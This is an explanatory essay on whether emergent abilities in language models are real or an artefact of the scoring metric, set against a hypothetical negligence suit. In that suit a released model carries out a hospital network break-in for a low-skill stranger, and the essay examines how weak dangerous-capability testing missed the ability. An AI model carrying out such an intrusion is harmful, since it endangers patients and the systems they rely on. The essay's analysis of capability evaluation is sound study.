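# Emergent AI abilities, the choice of metric, and foreseeability in negligence law

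## What is the dispute about emergent abilities, and why does it matter in a negligence case?

Language models are computer programs that learn, from very large amounts of text, to predict what comes next in a piece of writing. In doing so, they also pick up skills such as translation, arithmetic and programming, and larger models generally do better than smaller ones. On some tasks, though, models of increasing size fail completely until one succeeds. Researchers call such abilities emergent, but disagree about whether the models really change so abruptly or the scoring makes it look that way. The answer matters under negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness, because a defendant is generally liable only for harm that a reasonable person would have anticipated.

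In a hypothetical negligence case, a company trains a language model larger than its three earlier ones and releases it to the public. A few weeks later, a stranger with little technical skill uses the model to break into a hospital's computer network. The model finds a badly protected server, writes a program to exploit it, obtains an administrator's password and locks the hospital's records. For two days ambulances have to go elsewhere, and a patient whose treatment starts late suffers a permanent injury. The police never find the stranger, so the patient sues the developer.

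The developer answers that no earlier model could do this. Its engineers had given each of the three earlier models fifty attempts at breaking into a practice network, and every attempt had failed, so they saw no reason to run the test again on the new model.

### Tokens, loss and scores

Before a language model can process a text, software splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of rarer words. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about the Dutch city of Leiden, in which "beautiful" and "summer" stay whole but "Leiden" is split into "Lei" and "den". Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pre-training, the long first stage of training, it repeats this on a body of text that can run to trillions of tokens. After each batch of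 predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable.

Pre-training loss is the average error in these predictions, so lower is better. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.30.

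Loss falls in a regular way as models grow, and a scaling law is a fitted formula for that fall. Researchers train many models of different sizes, record the loss of each, and fit a curve. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind did this with more than 400 models. Their result, as van Duijn and colleagues give it, is

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in training. The 1.69 is a floor, since human writing is never fully predictable, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens the formula gives a loss of about 2.58. For one with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size of DeepMind's Chinchilla model, it gives about 1.94. Turned back into probabilities, that is a move from roughly 8 percent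 on the right token to roughly 14 percent. A developer can do this sum before paying for the larger model, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) traces the influence of scaling laws to exactly that: the pattern holds over so many orders of magnitude that cheap small models predict the loss of an expensive large one.

Whether a model can help someone break into a hospital, however, depends on its downstream capability, meaning its performance on a particular task. The regularity of the loss does not simply carry over to that performance. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, a 2026 paper on forecasting downstream performance, describes scaling laws as much noisier and less reliable when extended to downstream tasks.

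Researchers measure downstream capability with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test questions or tasks. BIG-Bench, which features prominently in the dispute, contains more than 200 tasks. Every benchmark also needs a metric, the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score, and the choice of metric can matter a great deal. Suppose a model is asked to add 512 and 269 and answers 780 instead of 781. It scores zero under an exact-match rule, but two out of three under a rule that counts correct digits. Exact match is a thresholded metric, which gives credit only for full success. A continuous metric gives partial credit, for instance for the probability that the model assigned to the right answer even when it chose another.

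The engineers in the hospital case used a thresholded metric, under which the model scored nothing unless it got into the practice network and took control. Some of those 150 zeros may have come from attempts that found the weak server and then stalled at the password, but the score sheet has no column for partial progress.

### The definition of 2022 and the two claims inside it

The usual definition comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). An ability is emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is ...". They took the general idea from the physicist Philip Anderson, whose 1972 essay "More Is Different" concerned the new properties that appear when simple parts combine in large numbers. On a chart of performance against model scale, performance on an emergent ability stays close to random guessing across a wide range of sizes, then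 climbs well above it once the models pass some threshold. The 2022 paper has been very influential, with more than 5,500 citations according to *Emergence* (2025), a review that covers fields from physics to sociology.

Addition is the simplest example. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), repeats figures that Ganguli and colleagues published in 2022 for sums with three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1 percent of them right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent. Someone who had only the first two results and drew a straight line through them on the usual chart, where equal steps along the bottom multiply the model's size by the same factor, would have expected about 30 percent from the largest model.

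The definition makes two claims. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, the best-known reply to it, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) call them sharpness and unpredictability. Sharpness means that the ability goes from absent to present almost at once as scale increases. Unpredictability means that nobody could have named beforehand the scale at which this happens. Schaeffer et al. argue that both usually come from the researcher's choice of metric, while the models themselves improve smoothly.

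Sharpness and unpredictability often appear together in this literature, but either can occur without the other. Water turns to steam abruptly at a known temperature, while a river that shifts its bed by only a metre a year may still end up somewhere no surveyor predicted. Wei and colleagues argue that an emergent ability is unpredictable because small models lack it, so extrapolating from their scores will not reveal it. That argument rules out only one method of forecasting. A developer might also look at the loss, partial scores, performance on easier tasks of the same kind, or outside experts' expectations.

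The paper's best evidence for unpredictability comes from Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and has little to do with how steep a curve is. OpenAI's GPT-3, published in 2020, did no better than chance on the test at 175 billion parameters when given one worked example. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, and they proposed trying another architecture at a similar size. Google's later PaLM model kept the same broad design, grew to 540 billion parameters, and beat chance. So the people who knew GPT-3 best had studied the failure and had not expected more scale to be enough. This is one episode, but a court would recognise this sort of evidence because it concerns what informed people believed at the time.

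The same paper complicates the developer's position, because Wei and colleagues accept that the threshold for an ability can vary between models. They list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which two older models, with 137 and 175 billion parameters, scored near chance, while a version of PaLM with 62 billion did better than chance. They suggest better training data and design differences as possible reasons. A record of failure in earlier models is therefore tied to their data and training methods, and is weaker evidence than it seems of what a model of a given size can do. Wei and colleagues also warned that risks could emerge as abilities do, without anyone having trained for them.

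### Where foreseeability comes in

To win, the patient has to establish every element of negligence. Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials for law students, lists five: duty, breach, cause, proximate cause and harm. Goldberg and Zipursky (2001), in *The Restatement (Third) and the Place of Duty in Negligence Law*, found that nearly every American state uses a list of four, but the list of five is more convenient here because it separates the two kinds of cause.

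| Element | What the patient must show | Does foreseeability matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The developer owed the patient an obligation to take reasonable care. | In some states |
| Breach | The developer took less care than a reasonable person would have taken against a foreseeable risk. | Yes |
| Factual cause | Without that lack of care, the injury would not have happened. | No |
| Proximate cause | The injury has a close enough connection with the risk that made the developer's conduct careless. | Yes |
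| Damage | The patient suffered a kind of harm for which courts award compensation. | No |

Foreseeability matters at breach because it makes no sense to blame people for omitting precautions against a danger they had no reason to expect. At proximate cause, the question is whether a reasonable person would have foreseen harm of the same general type as the harm that actually followed, according to Lewis & Clark Law School's teaching outline *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*. American courts differ on the role of foreseeability in duty. The Third Restatement, an influential statement of tort law by the American Law Institute, removes foreseeability from duty and places it under breach (Steenson, 2023). It also replaces the term "proximate cause" with "scope of liability".

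The hospital case is also difficult because a criminal stands between the developer and the patient. According to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, the modern trend is that misuse by a third party cuts off the defendant's liability if the defendant could not have foreseen it. In a similar example they discuss, a company releases a powerful system without carefully studying how people might misuse it, and a bad actor uses it to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. They think it plausible that the company would be liable under existing law. But they found little if any case law on developers of general-purpose models, and they could not say how courts would decide which injuries are unforeseeable.

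Legal scholars have since taken both sides. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that foreseeability will be an obstacle for plaintiffs, since AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) may cause harm in ways that are hard to predict. *Operational Agency* (2026) would not let developers argue that an outcome was unforeseeable if their own system was capable of predicting it.

Much of this legal writing concerns uncertainty about what a finished model will do on a given occasion. *Acting with AI* (2026), for example, points out that a developer cannot know which particular falsehood a model will produce in response to a new question. The developer in the hospital case instead claims that it did not know the new model had the ability at all. A developer could know that its model can break into networks without knowing whose network it will break into next. The research on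 emergent abilities is relevant only to the claim about ability, not to uncertainty about what a model will do on a given occasion.

### The puzzle

If the jumps are real, the 150 failures accurately showed what the earlier models could do, and the developer seems to have an excuse, because the ability arrived with no gradual improvement for a careful engineer to notice. If the jumps come from the metric, the earlier models were improving all along at finding weak servers, writing the programs and getting hold of passwords, and a test with partial credit would have recorded the improvement. The developer then seems to have no excuse, because the warning signs were present in its own models and its engineers had picked a score that could not register them.

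But an intruder who finds the hospital's server, exploits the flaw and then fails at the password has locked no records and delayed no treatment. Harm of this kind often requires end-to-end success, the completion of every step in one attempt. In that respect the pass-or-fail test, which looked like the developer's mistake, was a good match for the danger. If the engineers had kept a partial score and watched it rise from 40 to 50 to 60 percent over the three earlier models, they might still not have seen the danger, because they would have had to work out how high the score must go before whole break-ins began to succeed.

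Berti and colleagues remark that the argument over whether the jumps in ability are real is entirely about benchmark curves. In a negligence case, a judge or jury has to decide what information the engineers had before the release and what a reasonable developer would have concluded from it.

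## How can steady improvement look like a sudden jump?

Suppose a language model gets each token of an answer right nine times out of ten. Its exact-match score is 90 percent on one-token answers but only about 35 percent on ten-token answers, because the chances multiply. Schaeffer and colleagues built on this arithmetic to explain how a family of models could improve steadily with size while its test scores stayed near zero and then rose sharply.

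### From the loss to the score

Their starting point is a scaling law with fewer parts than DeepMind's:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is a positive constant and *α* is a negative one, so each tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by the same fraction. The formula leaves out the amount of training data and the floor of 1.69. Leaving out the floor is reasonable here because a sum has one right answer, and a good enough model could give that answer nearly all the probability. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes the same simplification for any question that a strong enough model could answer. Schaeffer and colleagues add that they do not need this exact curve, which only illustrates a smooth fall in loss.

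Undoing the logarithm in the loss gives the chance *p* of getting a single token right:

$$p = e^{-L(N)}$$

Suppose an answer is *K* tokens long, and the model has the same chance *p* of getting each token right, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is then *p* to the power *K*. The expected number of wrong tokens is *K* times the chance of getting any one token wrong, which is 1 − *p*.

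$$\text{exact match} \approx p^{K} \qquad\qquad \text{expected wrong tokens} \approx K(1-p)$$

Exact match measures the first quantity. The second is roughly what a continuous metric called token edit distance measures, namely how many tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. For answers of ten tokens the numbers are these:

| Chance of getting one token right | Loss per token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
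|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% | 0.1 |

The model's per-token accuracy rises most between the first and second rows, from 0.50 to 0.80. Errors per answer fall from five to two, and exact match rises by 11 points. Between 0.90 and 0.99, errors per answer fall by less than one, but exact match rises from 35 to 90 percent. Throughout the table, the number of wrong tokens falls in proportion to the error rate. Someone who plotted only exact match against model size would see a flat stretch and then a climb, and might well conclude that something had changed inside the later models.

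When answers are longer, a model needs higher accuracy on each token before its share of fully correct answers rises much. If answers are twenty tokens long, a model with a 0.9 chance of getting each token right gets only 12 percent of answers right, and it needs a chance of about 0.97 to get half of them right.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the independence assumption is false. They defend it only by saying that the resulting curves look like the published ones. They also concede that they are wrong to treat every token as equally hard, and that one step of the derivation uses a crude approximation.

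In addition, a forgotten carry can spoil more than one digit, so errors tend to cluster in the same answers and leave more of the other answers fully correct. In the extreme case, where every answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong, a model with a 0.5 chance per token would score 50 percent on exact match, instead of the 0.1 percent it would score if errors were independent. The expected number of wrong tokens would still be 5, because averages add up whether or not the errors are independent. The formula for wrong tokens is therefore fairly robust, but the formula for exact match depends too heavily on independence to predict a particular model's score. The exact-match formula still shows that a smooth fall in loss can produce a jump in the score.

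Multiple-choice questions, which are common in benchmarks, can also produce a jump. The usual rule gives a point if the model puts more probability on the right option than on any other. On a two-option question, if four models of increasing size give the right option probabilities of 0.30, 0.40, 0.49 and 0.51, the first three score nothing and the fourth gets full credit. The Brier score, a continuous alternative, is the squared gap between 1 and the probability on the right option, so lower is better. For the same four models, the Brier scores are 0.49, 0.36, 0.26 and 0.24.

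Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that when a hidden score rises smoothly with scale, a benchmark can still show a jump if it records only whether the score has passed a cutoff. But for a whole test to jump, many of its questions have to be close to their cutoffs at about the same model size. That may happen, but a cutoff alone does not guarantee it.

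Wei and colleagues had already seen part of this in 2022, when they measured loss on six BIG-Bench tasks where Google's LaMDA models seemed to acquire an ability suddenly. On all six, loss improved as models grew to about 27 billion parameters, even though their scores stayed close to chance. Wei and colleagues still thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to give credit for. The multiple-choice argument is a reply to that objection.

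### Why a small test reports zero

The model in the first row of the table gets about one answer in a thousand completely right. On a test of 100 questions, it has about a 91 percent chance of getting every question wrong. It would then score zero, the same as a model that could not do the task at all. A tester would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success.

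Schaeffer and colleagues describe this as a problem of resolution, meaning the smallest difference that a test can detect. With 100 questions scored by exact match, the lowest score above zero is 1 percent. A continuous metric can detect much smaller differences on the same test. The model gets about 500 of the 1,000 tokens in its answers wrong, while a slightly better model, with a 0.6 chance of getting each token right, would get about 400 wrong, a difference that is easy to detect. Under exact match, the better model would have a true success rate of 0.6 percent, so it too would score zero on 100 questions more often than not.

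Hu and colleagues instead kept the thresholded metric and took far more samples. In their method, PassUntil, a model answers the same question until an answer passes, with a limit of around 100,000 tries. The estimated success rate is the number of passes divided by the number of tries. They trained two series of models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and found that small models that ordinary tests would score at zero succeeded at rates on the order of one in 100,000. The rates rose steadily with model size. The method suits only tasks on which blind guessing scores zero, which rules out multiple choice.

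Hu and colleagues agree with the 2023 paper about resolution but not about changing the metric. They argue that a smooth curve for another quantity does not explain the sudden rise in exact match, which is what people running the test care about.

Error bars do not rescue a small test if the tester calculates them in the usual way. The standard formula for a success rate $\hat{\theta}$ over *n* attempts is

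$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{\theta}\,(1-\hat{\theta})}{n}}$$

When the score is zero, the whole expression is zero, so the error bar has no width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this wrongly suggests certainty. They recommend using the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian calculation instead. Each earlier model in the hospital case had zero successes in fifty attempts, and for that record both methods put the upper end of a 95 percent range at about 7 percent. The engineers' zeros are therefore compatible with a model that could never break in and with one that would succeed about once in fifteen attempts. That range applies only to the one practice network, and fifty attempts there reveal little about how the model would do against a differently configured network.

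Small tests are common in the areas where a dangerous ability would show up, because expert-made tasks are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues mention a set of 510 labelled contracts that cost an estimated $2 million. They find that specialised benchmarks often have only tens to hundreds of items per task. MLE Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, has 75 items.

### Three tests of the explanation

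So far this is a story about what could happen. Schaeffer and colleagues drew predictions from it and checked them in three settings.

Schaeffer and colleagues began with arithmetic in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, because the public could query those models. In March 2023 OpenAI offered four, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The researchers asked each to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt, and scored the same outputs in two ways. With exact match, performance jumped on four- or five-digit answers as the models got larger, but with token edit distance it improved smoothly.

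They also generated more test questions, which let them measure accuracy more finely. Every model in the family, including the smallest, then scored above chance on exact match. As the formulas predict, each extra digit in the answer cut the exact-match score by a roughly constant factor, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to the answer's length.

Because the outputs stayed fixed, the models cannot account for the difference between the two curves. The design is strong, but it uses only four models, and a line through four points can easily look smooth. The two largest models differ in size by a factor of 26. The jumps that Wei and colleagues had listed for GPT-3 fall inside that gap, at 13 billion parameters for three-digit sums, or at its upper end, at 175 billion for four- and five-digit sums.

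However, the gap is consistent with the third part of the explanation, after the metric and the size of the test, that researchers have too few large models to plot. Suppose each tenfold increase in model size halved the loss. A model family with a loss of 0.40 just before the gap would have a loss of about 0.15 just after it. Its score on ten-token answers would rise from 2 to 22 percent, with no results in between to show that the rise was gradual.

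In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a blog post answering critics of the 2022 paper, Wei objects that any partial credit for a sum is arbitrary. This is a fair criticism of edit distance. If the right answer is 781, then 780 and 181 each have one wrong digit, although 780 is off by 1 and 181 is off by 600. Token edit distance is useful for detecting underlying improvement in a model, but it is a poor measure of whether anyone could use the model's answers.

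Other model families with reported jumps, such as PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla, were closed to outsiders, so Schaeffer and colleagues analysed published results from BIG-Bench. They reasoned that an ability which really appears suddenly at some model size should do so under any reasonable metric. They searched for jumps with a formula from the BIG-Bench researchers. It divides the total rise in score across a model family by the size of a typical step between neighbouring models, so a flat line with one large step gets a high value. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed possible emergence.

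Since a high value only suggests a jump, they also used the 67 BIG-Bench tasks that Wei had listed by hand in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. In this data, emergent abilities appeared under just 4 of the 39 metrics, and two of these, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from the three researchers' university, gives the total number of metrics as 29, but the preprint and the published paper both give 39.

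The 92 percent would mean little if those two metrics were also the ones that scored most of the benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that BIG-Bench often scores a single task by several metrics, and the jumps did not appear under the others. They checked this more directly with LaMDA, whose outputs were available through BIG-Bench. They took tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped under multiple-choice grade, rescored them with the Brier score, and found that the jumps disappeared. This is better evidence than the count of jumps by metric because it again holds the model and the task fixed.

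Schaeffer and colleagues also suspect that luck produced some of the reported jumps. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families. The researchers put the number of combinations at around a million, though these figures multiply to 88,000. Either way, someone who searches that many curves should expect a few to jump by chance.

For their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to produce a jump in computer vision, where they knew of no claims of sudden abilities. They trained small networks called autoencoders to compress photographs and then rebuild them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then invented a new score, the share of images that a network rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff. Under this score, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability all at once.

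The researchers also trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to label handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose steadily with size, but a rule that gave credit only for labelling every character in a short sequence correctly produced a jump. A third type of network, trained to read handwritten digits, showed the same pattern. These experiments show that a scoring rule is enough to create an apparent jump, but they cannot show that one created any particular jump in a language model, so the arithmetic and LaMDA results matter more.

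### What the paper does not claim

The paper won an outstanding-paper award at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference, but the published version makes a weaker claim than the preprint. In the preprint of May 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the published version, they wrote that it was "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and added that both explanations could be true, with some abilities appearing abruptly and others seeming to jump because of the metric. Schaeffer's comments in the Stanford article date from the same month as the preprint and are just as strong. A lawyer who wants to quote the paper should check which version they have.

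Schaeffer and colleagues dispute earlier claims about particular models and tasks. Even in the preprint, they state plainly that their work does not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

They also made no forecasts. When they call the smooth curves predictable, they mean that the curves have the shape their formulas imply. All four GPT-3 models already existed, and the paper reports no test in which they fitted a curve to the three smaller models and compared its forecast for the largest with the actual result. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), the computer scientist Tianshi Li observes that the paper does not explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. In that sense, Li says, the abilities are still unpredictable.

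The paper suggests that continuous metrics are probably better for such forecasts, and that a tester who prefers a thresholded metric may need a lot of data to measure low success rates accurately. The engineers in the hospital case used a pass-or-fail rule with only fifty attempts per model.

Nobody would now use four-digit addition to probe the limits of a current model, but the precautions for interpreting such experiments are still useful. Zhao's checks to make before accepting that an ability is emergent include replacing exact match with a continuous score where possible, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, and looking for internal signs of progress that precede the jump. Other researchers have since applied similar checks to newer models and more tasks. According to the survey by Berti and colleagues, continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others.

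## Do any jumps remain when the metric is changed?

Some jumps remain when the metric is changed. The clearest cases come from experiments in which researchers trained their own, usually small, models and scored them by probability or loss. How sharp the jumps are depends on whether researchers compare models of different sizes or follow one model through training, and on whether they look at a single model or an average over many.

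The 2023 paper also may not have looked thoroughly for jumps. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated extra arithmetic questions, they plotted accuracy on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from 10 to 100 percent takes up the same height as a rise from 0.1 to 1 percent. Berti and colleagues point out that on the longer answers GPT-3's accuracy still rose from below 10 percent to nearly 100 percent at the largest size, and they see no reason to stop calling that a jump. They also question the cutoff in the BIG-Bench search, which counted a curve as emergent only if its total rise was more than 100 times the median step. In their example, four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent. The total rise is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the value is only 8.5. Berti and colleagues would accept values of 20 or more, which would still exclude this example.

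They add that scores with partial credit also jumped on a few of the tasks in the 2022 paper, including French-English translation and a task on the periodic table. These jumps are weaker evidence of a sudden change in the model than they seem, because a score for generated text depends on which token the model gives the highest probability, and that token can change suddenly while the probabilities change slowly. A better test uses the probabilities directly.

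### A tipping point in pre-training loss

Most charts of emergent abilities plot performance against model size. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, used pre-training loss instead of size, since a small model trained on a lot of text can outperform a large one trained on little. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. All the models had the same mix of text, method of splitting it into tokens and basic design, so their losses were comparable.

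On eight of 12 benchmarks, performance improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 11 percent on the right token, and then began to rise. These four were MMLU and C-Eval, which are multiple-choice exams in English and Chinese, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in both languages. All three models began to improve on them at about the same loss. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all stayed close to chance on the same four benchmarks.

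A shortage of test questions cannot explain the flat stretch on MMLU. The test set has 14,042 questions with four options each, so an accuracy even two percentage points above the 25 percent expected from guessing would stand out.

To check whether the metric was responsible, Du and colleagues rescored the two exams in two continuous ways. One was simply the probability that the model gave to the right option. It stayed flat and then rose once the loss had passed the same point. The other was the Brier score in its full form, which counts the wrong options as well as the right one:

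$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\left(y_{ij}-\hat{y}_{ij}\right)^2$$

Here *n* is the number of questions and *C* the number of options. For each option, $\hat{y}_{ij}$ is the probability the model assigned to it, and $y_{ij}$ is 1 if the option is right and 0 if wrong. A model with no information about the answer that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

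The Brier score did improve before the tipping point, which seems to support Schaeffer and colleagues. Du and colleagues reply that the score was still no better than 0.75 at that stage. A model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5 on average, and one that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75, but neither has learned anything about the questions. The score can therefore fall from 1.5 to 0.75 just because the model stops being confident without reason. The same applies to the four imaginary models of the last section, whose scores on a two-option question went from 0.49 to 0.24. Only the last of them beats a model that gives each option 50%, which scores 0.25 on the simpler version of the Brier score used there.

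Du and colleagues then applied this argument to the LaMDA result, where Schaeffer and colleagues had made jumps disappear by switching to the Brier score. They calculated what guessing would score on each of the four tasks in that chart, assuming that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided the score by the number of options. By their calculation, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing. If that assumption is right, most of each smooth curve shows the models' confidence becoming less misplaced, and the ability itself still appears only in the largest model.

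Studies that track only the probability of the right answer face a related objection. As a model learns to write fluent text, it may assign higher probability to both the right and the wrong options. Du and colleagues cite work by Xia and colleagues (2023) in which these probabilities began to separate only late in training. A smooth rise in the probability of the right answer would then be weak evidence that the model can pick it out.

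Du and colleagues propose a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if it is absent in models with higher pre-training loss and present in models with lower loss. They write performance above chance as

$$\text{performance}(L)=\begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L<\eta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where *η* is the tipping point and *f* grows as the loss *L* falls. Nothing in the formula requires a leap at *η*, since *f* can start at zero and grow slowly. In fact Du and colleagues describe performance on the four benchmarks as climbing gradually once the loss is below 2.2, although Berti and colleagues, summarising the same experiment, write of an abrupt improvement. The curve has a corner in it, where a flat line starts to slope. That is good evidence against the idea that the models had been getting better at these exams all along. It is not evidence of sharpness.

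The evidence is also uneven across the four benchmarks. Du and colleagues applied the continuous scores only to the two exams. They scored the maths problems by exact match, which could hide small success rates in the way Hu and colleagues described. On RACE, a reading test with a format similar to the exams, performance improved from the start. This is evidence against the idea that the exam results merely reflect models learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. Du and colleagues think the exams and RACE show different patterns because of how hard their questions are.

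An average can also stay flat while its parts move in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, separated easy questions from hard ones. As models grew, performance on hard questions first fell and later rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell and then rose again. At first the two trends cancelled out, and the average rose sharply when performance on easy questions began to improve again. Du and colleagues did not split their exams by difficulty, so the flat stretch in their charts could partly result from the same cancelling.

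The figure of 2.2 can't be applied to another developer's models, because loss depends on the training text and on how software splits it into tokens. But within one family, anyone who has seen the tipping point in one model can note the loss at which it occurred and look for it at the same loss in the next. Even this method may fail if the training text changes. Berti and colleagues cite Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), who found two models with the same perplexity (another way of expressing loss) but very different abilities after further training in a new language.

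Sometimes the jump appears in the loss itself. Berti and colleagues report that Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text and measured how many of the facts their models learned. A model memorised almost nothing when biographies made up less than a certain share of the mix, even if each fact had appeared thousands of times. Model size had a similar threshold. Both thresholds also appeared in the loss on held-out text, which has no pass mark that could have produced them.

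### Copies that differ only in their random seed

A single number, the random seed, determines a network's random starting parameters and the order of its training data. Two models with the same design, size and data but different seeds usually end up with nearly the same pre-training loss. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, asked whether such models also end up with the same abilities.

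They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 copies at each model size. At many sizes the copies formed two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. Since exact match might have caused the split, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a continuous error score:

$$\text{error}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\max_{i}\,L_i(x)$$

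Here $L_i(x)$ is the loss on the *i*-th token of answer *x*, and *n* is the number of answers. Like exact match, the score depends on the worst token of each answer, but it has no cutoff between right and wrong. The two clusters remained when this score was used.

An average over seeds hides this. Suppose that a copy which fails to learn a task scores 2 percent and one which learns it scores 90 percent, and that larger models learn it more often:

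| Model size | Copies that learn the task | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 11% | 2% |
| Second | 30% | 28% | 2% |
| Third | 60% | 55% | 90% |
| Largest | 90% | 81% | 90% |

The average climbs steadily, but no copy scores near 28 or 55 percent. Someone who trains just one model of each size draws a single copy from each row. With these numbers, the resulting chart has about a 71 percent chance of showing one clean jump, at the second, third or fourth size. About a quarter of the time, a larger model will fail where a smaller one succeeded. The charts in the 2022 paper could have this problem, because Wei and colleagues plotted each point from a separate model.

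The addition experiment followed the same pattern as the table. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of copies with more than 20 percent accuracy mostly grew gradually. The exception was that successful copies appeared suddenly at three layers, or at two attention heads when Zhao and colleagues varied width instead. One-layer models were perfect on sums of the lengths they had trained on but never managed longer ones, however wide they were. Zhao and colleagues take the point where successful copies appeared as the minimum capacity for the task. This threshold was real, but it was well below the size at which most copies succeeded, and a chart of single models would not have shown it in the right place.

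Training hundreds of copies of a large model would cost too much, so for their language experiments Zhao and colleagues took two existing models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, then trained 80 copies of each model on various mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5 percent of the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero. At 10 percent, they split into a cluster scoring near zero and a cluster scoring 25 percent or above. When MMLU made up more than 20 percent, all 80 scored around 25 percent or above. Copies of the larger model already scored at that level with the 10 percent mixture.

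The split at 10 percent also appeared in the loss on MMLU questions, and a statistical test found less than a 0.1 percent chance of a pattern this uneven if there were only one cluster. The distribution of loss on ordinary text had a single smooth peak. But guessing scores 25 percent on MMLU. Many of the "successful" copies had learned only to reply with one of the four letters, which the models could already do before the researchers removed their last layers. The experiment shows that a skill can be all or nothing in a real language model, although this skill is very modest.

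A developer that trains one copy of each model, as in the hospital case, can see an ability appear in a jump even if the chance of its appearing had been rising gradually with model size. The three earlier models may therefore have failed partly by chance, and another copy of the third model, trained in exactly the same way, might have got in.

### What changes inside the model

If the jump is real for a single model, something inside it should change at the same time. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for that change in Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each.

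The tasks were very simple. In one, the model sees a sequence of numbers, then the same sequence without its last number, which it must supply. In another, it reads a sentence about two people and must identify which of them is receiving something. Baherwani and colleagues tracked the probability the model gave to the correct next token, which is a continuous metric. It stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. Copies were saved every 1,000 steps for most of the 143,000-step training run. The timing of the jump varied with the random seed. Some of the smallest models never learned to repeat the sequence, but all ten seeds did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters.

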